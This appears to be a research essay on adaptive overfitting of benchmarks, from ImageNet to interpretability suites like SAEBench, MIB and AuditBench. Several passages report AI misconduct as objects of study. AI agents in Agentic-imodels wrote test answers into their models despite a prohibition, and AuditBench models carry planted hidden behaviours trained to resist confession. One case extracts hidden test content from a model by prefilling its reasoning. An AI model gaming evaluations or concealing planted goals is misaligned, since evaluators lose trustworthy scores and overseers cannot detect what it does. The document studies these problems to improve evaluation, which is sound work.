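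Harder images are a more likely cause of the drops. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how often paid workers had matched each image to its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the version whose images were matched least often, 3 points lower on the middle one and 2 points higher on the one whose images were matched most often. Changing how the researchers selected correctly labelled images could therefore produce the whole drop or remove it.

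The study doesn't rule out all adaptive overfitting. If years of reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking would also have stayed the same. Recht and colleagues note that detecting this would probably require new data drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old.

Kaggle competitions come closer to that ideal, because the host divides a single test set into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to the summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel,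 though with considerable variance, and that they differ widely in some competitions.

### Why the damage was small

One explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made mistakes independently, this would happen with probability

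μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

The average over all pairs would then be 0.62, but it was 0.85. All 66 models classified the same 28 per cent of the images correctly and the same 5 per cent incorrectly.

When models are similar, as with SAE variants that share errors, searching through a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high score by luck. By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

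These figures apply to models fixed in advance. For adaptive searches, Mania and colleagues could prove a better guarantee only by assuming that all the models a search might reach are similar enough. This assumption seems plausible for an automated search they ran on CIFAR-10, where pairs of models agreed about 97.5 per cent of the time on average.

The number of classes also matters. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no task but only once in a thousand on ImageNet, so the score of a random list reveals much less about the right answers. Feldman and colleagues proved that, with m classes and not too many queries, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels can gain at most about

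√( k / (nm) )

ignoring a logarithmic factor. Getting the same inflated score therefore takes at least m times as many queries, roughly speaking, as the simple rate √(k/n) would suggest. This protection weakens if the attacker already has a good model, which can narrow most images down to two likely labels. Even so, the best attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries. Feldman and colleagues add that such attacks are too sophisticated for a well-meaning researcher to carry out by accident.

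Blum and Hardt suggest a third explanation, based on researchers' habits. Someone who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect using the Ladder. Recht and colleagues thought either this habit or a limited range of models could explain their results, but had little evidence to choose between them.

### Research agents and short descriptions

In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description can contain little information about particular test examples. To make this exact, suppose there are only M possible descriptions and each leads to one model. The formula for k models fixed in advance then applies with M in place of k.

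AI agents suit this experiment because researchers can start a fresh one with no memory of earlier results. An agent running on Claude Opus developed models by repeatedly checking their scores on a validation set. A second agent summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens, and a third tried to rebuild the model from only that summary and the training data. The experiment covered eight datasets, including census records, images and language modelling. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5 per cent of the original's validation score or beat it. One language-model recipe with about 30 design choices could be rebuilt from a 16-token summary, but not from an 8-token one.

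In another experiment, the researchers hid the scores and told the agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, this agent did as well as, or slightly better than, the agents that saw full scores. The exact scores evidently helped little, which supports Blum and Hardt's account of why reuse does so little harm.

Limiting the feedback also limits how wrong a score can be. The researchers allowed at most 50 queries and seven improvements, which leaves about 14 million possible sequences of answers leading up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the score for that improvement is therefore wrong by at most 4.7 points, at an overall confidence of 95 per cent.

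Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on separate held-out data. Fresh agents given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and they also failed on 6 of the other 64.

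This is good evidence that short descriptions cannot pass on the gains from crude cheating, such as training on the validation examples, but weaker evidence about ordinary tuning. A lucky learning rate or random seed fits into a few tokens, so a fresh agent could reproduce a small inflated gain along with the real ones. The formal guarantee for the summaries is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 examples, it would allow an error of about 20 points.

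### Tuning directly on the test set

The studies of old benchmarks had to infer adaptive overfitting from the final scores of existing models. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026) deliberately produced it and measured it. They note that tuning on the test set is already common. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, keeps the version of a model that scores best on the same data researchers use to report results.

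They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with eight architectures for each. In every run, they tried 30 random settings, then selected one by its validation score and one by its test score. The adaptive overfitting gap is

gap = A(setting chosen on the test set) − A(setting chosen on the validation set)

where A is accuracy on the test set. If the two choices scored 94.8 and 94.7 per cent, the gap would be 0.1 points. It can never be negative, because the test-based choice is by definition the one with the highest test score.

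| Benchmark | Task | Runs with no gap | Average gap, by architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Classifying simple signals | 41% | 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying images | 48% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| MRPC | Detecting paraphrases | 13% | 1.0 to 1.6 points |

Of the runs with no gap, 98 per cent on the first two benchmarks and 90 per cent on MRPC had selected the same setting both ways. Looking at the test set gives no advantage when one setting is clearly best.

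For 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in the table, the average gap was smaller than the normal variation between runs. That comparison understates the problem, because averaging many runs reduces random variation but not the bias. On MRPC, the variation was about 1.4 points for a single run but only about 0.26 for an average of 30 runs, well below the gap.

The finding about rankings is more reassuring. Tuning every model on the test set left their order unchanged on three of the five benchmarks. On the other two, the only change was that a single pair of neighbouring models, whose scores were too close to tell apart, swapped places.

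But rankings hold only if everyone tunes in the same way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned two language models on validation data for MRPC, XLNet scored 84.8 per cent and ALBERT 84.3. Tuning ALBERT alone on the test set would have raised its score to 85.7, putting it ahead. They accept that such a comparison favours the test-tuned model, and they urge researchers to report test tuning.

They also tested their selected CIFAR-10 settings on the new test images that Recht and colleagues collected. The two selection methods did about equally well there, so the advantage on the original test data was not a real improvement.

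The experiment probably understates how much a determined team could overfit, because random search does not learn from earlier results, while a person or an AI agent could use each score to plan the next attempt. The experiment also measured a single search with 30 settings, not the combined effect of many teams using the same test set for years.

### Unequal access, contamination and saturation

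Chatbot Arena shows how unequal treatment can distort a public ranking. The site asks visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer and turns their votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten private variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above another would win about 64 per cent of their comparisons.

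That gain may not all be luck. By the best-of-n calculation, a gain of 100 points from ten variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Some of this spread could reflect real differences in quality, in which case the chosen variant would be better than average. New votes on the published model would remove the part of its score that came from luck, but they would not help a rival that had been allowed only one attempt.

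This is consistent with the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle. Private testing can inflate a score without adaptive overfitting, that is, even when a company learns nothing from one variant that helps it design the next. The stable rankings in the test-tuning study also depended on giving every model the same number of attempts.

Contamination is a separate problem that mainly affects language models. If a model's training text includes the test questions and answers, the model can score well by remembering them, even if its developers never looked at the test scores. Limiting queries to the test set doesn't prevent this. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own experiment, since Claude may have seen some of the public datasets in training. They banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, and suggest using datasets collected after the agent's training ended.

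A benchmark can also stop being useful because models become too good at it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning they could no longer reliably separate the best models. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, a score of 98 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a lead of half a point could easily be due to chance. Saturation doesn't imply overfitting, because the models may have mastered the task. If they have, they would score just as high on new questions of the same difficulty, so those questions wouldn't separate them any better.

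## Whether those findings apply to interpretability suites

Model rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 held through years of reuse, but those benchmarks had large test sets and labels that matched what people wanted to know. Interpretability suites have smaller test sets, few independent tasks, and labels that may miss the property of interest. However, they have fewer competitors, which should make overfitting less likely.

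### Test examples and submissions

On a yes-or-no test with n examples, the typical size of the chance error in a score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true accuracy. When p is near one half, this is about 0.5/√n.

| Test examples | Standard error | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.002 | ImageNet |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | One sparse-probing task in SAEBench |
| 50 | 0.071 | Multiple-choice questions in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark |

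*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The competition's test sets ranged from 50 questions about the colours of objects to 1,188 school science questions. Only four teams entered, submitting ten methods in total, whereas ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on one test set.

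A lucky winner is less likely when few methods are compared, but the size of the test matters much more. If ten methods are fixed in advance and scored on 1,000 examples, the standard formula guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, only that each measured accuracy is within 5.5 percentage points of the true value. With 50,000 examples, the margin is 1.3 points even for a million such methods.

The number of entries also understates the number of attempts. The competition released a public test set so that teams could improve their methods faster, and developers run SAEBench on their own computers. Nobody knows how many versions these teams and developers scored before publishing one.

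The study of test-set tuning also suggests that small datasets are easier to overfit. Fregonara and colleagues could detect an advantage from choosing settings on the test set after trying about three on the paraphrase task, which had 4,076 examples in all, and about 13 on CIFAR-10, which had 60,000.

### Why tasks can matter more than examples

SCR uses two datasets, the original version of sparse probing uses five, and the later version uses 113. AuditBench has 14 behaviours. These are small samples of the concepts and behaviours a language model might have, and adding examples of each one does not make the sample of concepts larger.

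Statisticians call this clustered sampling. A survey that interviews a thousand people in each of two towns learns a lot about those towns but little about the country. For two SAEs, let the measured lead of one over the other on task t be

lead on task t = δ + uₜ + eₜ

Here δ is the average lead over all the tasks that matter, uₜ is how far the true lead on this task differs from that average, and eₜ is the error from using a limited number of examples. If uₜ has a standard deviation of τ, and the difference between the SAEs on a single example has a standard deviation of σ, then with T independent tasks and n examples of each,

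variance of the average lead = τ²/T + σ²/(Tn)

More examples shrink only the second term. Suppose that the true lead typically varies by three points between tasks, so τ is 0.03, and that on 10 per cent of examples one SAE is right and the other wrong, which makes σ about 0.32. With these invented but plausible figures, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Standard error of the average lead |
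|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 14 | 1,000 | 0.8 points |
| 113 | 1,000 | 0.3 points |

With only two tasks, using a hundred times as many examples hardly helps, because the variation between tasks (τ) remains. Rerunning with new seeds doesn't measure τ either, so a lead can be repeatable on SAEBench and still disappear on other concepts. This matters for any claim that one SAE is better than another in general, though someone who only wants to remove gender from biographies can ignore τ.

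Related tasks also count for less than their number suggests. If tasks come in groups of m, and the leads within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tasks is

T(effective) = T / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

SCR has eight pairs of classes, drawn from two datasets. With four pairs from each and a correlation of 0.5 between pairs from the same dataset, they are equivalent to about three independent tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets include three about historical figures, and names such as "nyc_borough_Manhattan" suggest that other groups also share a source. If the datasets came in groups of five with the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 38 independent tasks. The correlation has to be estimated from the methods' results, because tasks that look similar may not affect methods in similar ways. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) makes a similar point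 about choosing datasets by their features.

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample, but researchers usually choose tasks that are easy to label or that a model already does well, so its standard errors are too small.

A method's score in the competition can vary widely between tasks and models. One measure was the gap between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. The best possible score was 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7. A method that traces whole computational paths scored 0.02 on the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Another method came within 0.04 of the best score on eight of nine combinations of task and model, but on the ninth it scored 0.45, while the best method scored 0.09. That test had only 50 questions, so chance may have contributed. The language models tested are evidently a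 small sample too, and many SAE papers use just one layer of one model.

### Similar methods and small improvements

Competing ImageNet models made many of the same mistakes, which made comparisons between them more precise. If two methods have similar accuracy and exactly one of them is right on a fraction d of the n examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(d/n). With 1,000 examples and a d of 5 per cent, this is 0.7 percentage points. If their errors were unrelated and each method were right about half the time, it would be 2.2 points.

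SAE variants may benefit in the same way, since many are small changes to one design. However, similar designs can still learn different latents. Chanin cites a finding that SAEs trained from different seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Probes on those latents could still make the same mistakes, but to find out, researchers would need to compare the probes' answers example by example, as Mania and colleagues did for ImageNet.

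Similar errors help only if the real differences between models or methods are large enough to detect. The eight CIFAR-10 models in the test-tuning study ranged from 92.3 to 95.4 per cent accuracy, a spread about 25 times the average gain from tuning on the test set, so a little overfitting is unlikely to change their order. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small, by contrast, eight of the ten circuit methods with published scores got either 0.02 or 0.03.

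A test can also be too easy to reveal a real improvement. In Chanin's artificial version of sparse probing, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the known features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

### What the labels measure

An ImageNet label identifies what is in a photograph, which is also what a user of an image classifier wants to know. The labels in SAEBench describe the text, for example by giving the profession of the person in a biography. Researchers want to know how the language model represents professions, and a probe can predict the label without showing how the model does this.

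*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition proposal, objects that existing benchmarks test methods in "rudimentary and/or synthetic settings". The competition would instead test whether interpretability methods can distinguish models that solve hard reasoning problems robustly from those that rely on strategies that fail when the problem is varied.

Stable rankings are no comfort when a metric is invalid, as SCR seems to be with 500 ablated latents.

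### Careful selection and cheap search

Large differences between designs, such as the Matryoshka SAEs' lead, seem to carry over, which is the best reason for reassurance. Equal tuning may also preserve rankings, as it did in the test-tuning study.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports how much seed selection improved probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds, chose a seed on validation data, and measured its error on separate test data. Compared with a typical seed, the chosen seed lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003. Switching from a simple linear probe to the best design lowered it by much more, from 0.064 to 0.025.

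However, the three best designs performed too similarly to rank reliably, though a leaderboard would still have put one of them first. When the researchers simulated the whole selection process by resampling their results, the selected probe beat its two closest alternatives in 51 and 48 per cent of comparisons.

Automated search makes such close contests more common, because it multiplies the number of attempts. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports a time of 20 minutes per SAE. At that rate, an agent could try 72 designs a day, and if all 72 were equally good, the best result would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high. In the comments, another researcher reported that a group of Claude agents had raised the F1 score on the same artificial model to 0.989, above the supervised probe's 0.97. That improvement may be real, but the researcher had not tested it on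 SAEBench.

The Gemini team also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automatically improving code, to design probes. One team member said that a large drop in error early in the search came from "climbing randomness". The final probes still beat the simple probes on held-out data, so a search can find real improvements even when part of its progress is luck.

Unequal tuning is also more likely when search takes little effort, since an agent can try 72 versions of a new SAE while leaving the established one at its default settings.

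### The missing replication

Fresh examples of the same task replace only the error eₜ in the formula above and leave uₜ unchanged. For instance, the competition's private "Mary and John" test uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. It could expose a method fitted to particular names, but not one that works only on this kind of sentence.

An interpretability counterpart of the ImageNet replication would need to change more than the examples:

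1. Researchers fix all the settings of the published SAEs and other methods before they see any new results.
2. They rebuild each task from similar sources with the original instructions. For example, they collect new biographies and reviews, and choose new cities for RAVEL.
3. They add concepts that the suite has never used. With a τ of 0.03, they would need 36 independent tasks to bring the standard error of a lead down to half a point.
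4. They repeat the tests on other language models. Public SAEs already exist for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B, so it would need new prompts.
5. They score everything with several seeds and compare the old and new rankings after each change. For automated interpretability, they should also redraw the example texts, which van der Ben and colleagues recommend as the cheapest check of stability.

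Changing the biographies and the concepts separately would help distinguish the explanations. If the rankings stayed the same with new biographies but changed with new concepts, the suite would be too narrow. If they changed when only the biographies were new, the cause could be adaptive overfitting, noise, or a different mix of biographies.

SAEs released before the suite could serve as a control group. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope in August 2024, four months before SAEBench's trial version, so its developers could not have tuned it on the released suite. The researchers could then calculate

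excess drop = average drop of later SAEs − average drop of earlier SAEs

If the earlier SAEs fell from 70 to 66 on the rebuilt tasks and the later ones fell from 76 to 69, the later ones would have dropped 3 points more. Overfitting could explain the difference, but so could a harder test that lowers high scores more than low ones. A fairer check is to fit a line relating old scores to new ones for the earlier SAEs, then see whether the later ones fall below it.

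Scoring 200 SAEs with five seeds each would be feasible. At one to two hours per evaluation, it would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours of computing, compared with about 8,000 for the test-tuning study. Collecting and checking the new tasks would probably be harder.

### Partial versions

No published study appears to have carried out the whole experiment. The closest measurement concerns models of tabular data, such as house prices, rather than the inside of language models. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to invent statistical models that are both accurate and easy for a language model to understand. In each test, a language model read a printed description of a fitted model and answered a question about it, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input.

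The researchers randomly divided 200 tests into 43 for development and 157 held out. Over nine runs, the agents produced 467 models. Some scored well on the development tests but much worse on the held-out ones. These models often had answers to the development questions written into their descriptions, even though the prompt prohibited this.

This is direct evidence of inflated scores, but the agents could read the questions, so it is closer to leaked answers than to gradual tuning on scores. After excluding the models with suspicious drops, the researchers found a correlation of 0.65 between the two sets of scores, across 228 models from four runs. Excluding those models makes the agreement look better than it was. But a score of 70 per cent on 43 tests has a standard error of 7 points, so the correlation would be well below 1 even without overfitting.

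Many of the new models still did better than established ones on the held-out tests. One predicted almost as well as the most accurate established model and passed 71 per cent of the tests, while the established model passed 17 per cent. But the agents had made many attempts, while the 16 established models ran with their packages' default settings. The random split also put the same six kinds of question in both sets, so the held-out tests did not measure performance on new kinds of question.

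Jørgensen and Hansen ran a smaller check on steering language models. Before trying their own labels, they drew 100 random SAE latents, kept the existing descriptions, and scored both SAE steering and prompting on them. The results were largely consistent with AxBench's original ones, so the original results did not depend on an unusual choice of concepts. This is little evidence about adaptive overfitting, because the SAEs predated AxBench and nobody had tuned them on it. Their main experiment, with Stack Exchange tags, changed both the concepts and the way of choosing latents, so it was not a clean replication.

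## Private test sets, changing tasks and harder targets

Organisers of a task suite can check for overfitting by developers without waiting for a replication. They can hide some of the test examples, hide whole tasks, replace the tasks on a schedule, or build networks whose inner workings they already know. These protections catch different failures, and each one costs money or reduces precision or realism.

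### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built a private test into the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has two tracks. In circuit localization, a method must find the parts of a network that perform a task, and in causal variable localization, it must find where the network stores a particular quantity.

An entry to the circuit track scores every connection in the network by importance. The evaluation software uses these scores to build nine circuits, the smallest limited to 0.1 per cent of the network and the largest to 50 per cent. It then calculates the faithfulness f of each one, which is 1 for a circuit that matches the full network. Plotting f against the share k of the network that the circuit keeps gives a curve, and the benchmark takes two areas from it:

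CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain half the network, then improve linearly until they contain all of it. Its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits do only slightly better, with a CMD of about 0.7.

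CPR can exceed 1, because leaving out components that favour the wrong answer makes a circuit perform better than the whole network. The best competition entry scored 2.43 for the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 Small. Circuits like these prefer "Mary" much more strongly than GPT-2 does, so they describe GPT-2 poorly. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help a model do well, and CMD to explain how it behaves. The same entry can do well on both because the software builds separate circuits for each, ranking connections by their signed importance for CPR and by the size of their effect, in either direction, for CMD.

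The causal variable track tests a method's claims by copying features of the model's activations from one question to another. For example, one of the benchmark's questions states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with "brown" listed as option D. A method might claim that certain features store the position of the right answer. The software then replaces those features with the ones from another question whose answer is B. If the claim is correct, the model should now answer B. The score is the share of swaps that have the expected effect.

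Most tasks have a training set, a validation set and two test sets. Anyone can download the public test set, but to get a score on the private one, users must upload their circuits to a leaderboard. In the second track, they upload a featurizer, the function that turns activations into features. The private "Mary and John" sentences use unseen names and objects. The other private tests mostly contain more questions of the same kind, and the one for the multiple-choice task about colours has only 50. Hiding those questions makes them harder to tune on but doesn't reduce the sampling error that comes from having so few.

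### Results of the 2025 competition

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, and one team entered two methods in the other track. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the importance scores from four existing methods, three of them fast approximations and the fourth a slower method that learns which connections it can remove. Averaging all four gave the best or joint best CPR in each of the three settings they entered.

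In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) noticed that some connections seemed to help the model on one sample of the training data and hurt it on another. This was true of 9.1 per cent of the connections they checked in GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task. They resampled the data ten times, discarded the unstable connections, and got particularly good CMD scores.

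Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. The teams also left out many settings. The combined method has scores for three of the 11 pairings of a task and an ordinary language model, so its overall rank is unknown. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited memory or computing time may explain the gaps.

In the causal variable track, the baseline was distributed alignment search, which learns to rotate the activations so that a variable lines up with a few dimensions. The team added non-linear functions to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate for changing a city's country rose from 58 to 70 per cent, but the rate for a variable from two-digit addition did not improve (54 per cent before and 53 after).

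Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear featurizer can be flexible enough to find a variable that the model does not contain. A private test set cannot reliably expose this fault, because the featurizer may also produce the expected answers on new questions. A better check would be to train the featurizer on a network with random weights. If it finds the variable there too, the score reflects the featurizer's flexibility rather than a variable in the model.

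### Comparing public and private scores

Mondorf and colleagues published scores on both test sets, which allows a small direct check for overfitting. The table gives their average CPR over three settings: the "Mary and John" task in two models and the colour questions in one.

| Method | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| Slow method, started from a fast one | 1.61 | 1.75 |
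| Average of three fast methods | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Average of all four | 1.76 | 1.83 |

The combined method led the baseline by 0.21 on the public test and 0.24 on the private one, so there is no sign that its advantage came from fitting the public examples. The team had plenty of freedom to overfit because they tuned the slow method's settings on validation data and had 17,496 possible combinations to choose from, although their search would have tried only some of these.

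One limit of the check is that Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the baselines, so they copied the baseline's public scores from the MIB paper and advise treating their own public scores with caution. Another is that the order of the two middle methods changed, mainly because of the 50 colour questions. On those, the average of three fast methods fell from 0.99 to 0.79, while the slow method rose from 0.99 to 1.16.

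The competition's published results make the comparison harder. Arad and colleagues present their tables as private-test results, but the baseline rows match the public scores in the MIB paper. For the best existing method, they list CPRs of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16, whereas Mondorf and colleagues give private scores of 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15. The average of three fast methods seems to lead by 0.05 when the baseline is the public figures, but that lead disappears when the private figures are used.

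The MIB paper gives yet another private score, 1.61, for the baseline on the colour questions. If that is correct, none of Mondorf and colleagues' three methods beat the baseline there.

Nikankin and colleagues provide a different comparison. They chose their methods on the validation sets and then scored them on the public tests, in six settings for each metric. Averaging their published figures gives:

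| Average improvement over the baseline | Validation | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.147 | 0.024 |
| CMD | 0.0035 | −0.0013 |

Only about a sixth of the CPR improvement on the validation set carried over to the test set, and the average CMD improvement became a small loss. The paper reports the test scores in its main results, but a team that published its validation scores instead would have overstated its CPR gain about sixfold.

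Some of this shrinkage probably comes from choosing methods on small samples. For the colour questions in Gemma-2, with 50 examples in each set, a CMD improvement of 0.019 on the validation set became a loss of 0.003 on the test set. Selection is a less convincing explanation for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, where the CPR gain fell from 0.247 to 0.016, because that validation set has 10,000 sentences and the researchers compared only four combinations of methods and three numbers of resamplings. The baseline's score also fell, from 2.93 to 2.49, so the validation and test sentences may themselves differ.

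In the MIB paper, the best existing method has a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set of harder school science questions and 0.31 on the private one. Overfitting almost certainly didn't cause this gap, because the method predates the benchmark and couldn't have been developed on its public questions. Chance is also an unlikely cause, since each set has 586 questions. A difference between the two sets or an error in the evaluation is more plausible.

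### How a private test fails

Developers can overfit a private test using only its scores, so organisers have to limit submissions or the detail of the feedback. They also have to protect the data. In MIB's causal variable track, entrants could supply their own Python code for loading a featurizer and choosing which words to change. This code could copy the private examples unless the organisers isolate it from outside systems.

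Hidden tests can also leak into the training data of language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a case involving Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a mainstream benchmark. In a task on musical harmony, a hidden test checks that each of four voices stays within a certain range, but the task's instructions do not give these ranges. Researchers asked the model to list its instructions and wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. The model then stated all four ranges.

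This suggests that the model had seen the hidden test, but it is weaker evidence than recalling an arbitrary password would be, because music textbooks also give standard vocal ranges. Interpretability suites face the same risk wherever a language model acts as judge or investigator. An agent trained on a suite's answers may appear to get them from an SAE.

### Held-out behaviours in AuditBench

To test whether a method works on other tasks, researchers have to keep whole tasks out of development, because a private set of more "Mary and John" sentences only tests the same task. AuditBench partly does this. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the 14 planted behaviours, including concern for animal welfare and loyalty to Russia. Each of the six was planted once through transcripts and once through documents, and all 12 models had the weaker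 training against confession.

For design decisions, Sheshadri and colleagues asked a language model whether a tool's output gave strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Running the full agent for every decision would have taken too much compute, because evaluating one tool takes 56 × 16 = 896 investigations and the agent writes about 25,000 tokens in each. Using the language model's judgements, they compared nine strengths for steering, 11 filter settings for the SAE tool and 15 for the logit lens.

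The headline averages appear to include the development models. The paper does not mention excluding them, and its figures fit only if they are included. For document-trained models with weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs. This matches 194 successes in the 224 runs (14 × 16) that cover all 14 behaviours. Excluding the six development behaviours would leave 128 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 128 gives 86.6 per cent.

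If tuning raised a tool's success on the development models by x points, it would raise the average over all 56 models by 12x/56, or about 0.2x. The effect is larger within the group where white-box tools helped, because six of its 14 models were development models:

inflation of the group average = 6x/14 ≈ 0.43x

White-box tools beat plain chat by 6.7 points in this group. If tuning had added 10 points on the development models, it would account for 4.3 of those 6.7 points. The most striking SAE success was also on a development model, the one sceptical of AI regulation.

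However, the transcript-trained models with the same weaker training also included six development models, and white-box tools gained less than a point on that group. If tuning were the main cause, the tools should have done better on both groups. The way the behaviour was planted is therefore a better explanation, though tuning may have contributed.

A cleaner score would use only the 32 models with the eight behaviours that were not used in development. Sheshadri and colleagues publish results for every model, so readers could calculate it. However, this score would be less precise. If a tool's lead has a standard deviation of 25 points across behaviours, going from 14 behaviours to eight raises the standard error of its average lead from 6.7 points to 8.8.

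Held-out behaviours also stop being held out once developers see the results and adjust their tools. Since the same procedure produced all the models, a tool that detects by-products of that procedure would do well whether or not a behaviour was held out.

### Replacing the tasks

Organisers can deal with gradual leakage and tuning by replacing the tasks. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark launched in 2024, collects new problems from coding contests and records when each one appeared, so users can score a model on only the problems published after its training ended. In early results, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. Other models' scores were steadier over time, so the later problems were probably not just harder. This suggests contamination, which users would have missed without the publication dates.

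Even small changes to a task can expose overfitting. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites tests called MaxxBench, in which models that did well on familiar programming tasks did much worse after slight changes to the requirements or starting code.

Interpretability has no steady supply of new problems with known answers. Mueller and colleagues intend MIB to be a "living benchmark" that grows over time, and Sheshadri and colleagues released the procedure that generates AuditBench's models. The simplest change would be to test methods on a newly released language model, since the existing questions and labels would still apply. But researchers would have to rerun each method on the new model, which must also be able to do the task. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model answers at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly.

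Planting a new behaviour takes more work. Sheshadri and colleagues had to generate thousands of conversations and documents for each behaviour and then train every model in two stages. Mistakes at any stage can spoil the test. About 11 per cent of the examples used for the stronger training against confession accidentally taught models to write the user's next message. The researchers discovered this only when they scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts and saw the fault in a fifth of them. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment in the paper.

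Some new models will also fail to show the intended behaviour clearly enough. Only seven of the 13 smaller AuditBench models passed Kane and colleagues' screening, so organisers should expect to make more models than they need.

Changing the tasks also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose an established SAE scored 70 on last year's tasks and scores 64 on this year's, while a new SAE scores 68 on this year's. The new SAE is four points better on the same tasks, although its score is lower than last year's 70. Readers can see this only if somebody scores the established SAE on the new tasks.

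Rescoring SAEs is easy because anyone with the trained weights can test them on a new concept. Circuits are harder to rescore because a circuit for the "Mary and John" task cannot be scored on arithmetic. To test the method on arithmetic, the organisers need the code that found the circuit and enough computing power to rerun it. MIB's leaderboard collects circuits, so its organisers can score submissions on new examples of an old task but not on a new task.

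### Networks with known circuits

Fresh tasks don't fix an invalid metric. To check the metric, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know, just as SynthSAEBench provides known features for SAEs. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to follow known circuits.

They start with a simple program and decide which component of the network should hold each of its variables. In a program that adds numbers, for example, one component might hold the digit to carry. They then train the network to meet three conditions:

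- It gives the right answers.
- When the software copies a chosen component's activations from another input, the network's answer changes just as the program's answer would if that variable changed.
- When the software does the same to a component outside the circuit, the answer stays the same.

The third condition prevents the network from performing the computation outside the circuit. Because the researchers know which connections belong to the circuit, they can check whether each connection a method includes is correct, and don't have to infer the method's success from how well its circuit performs.

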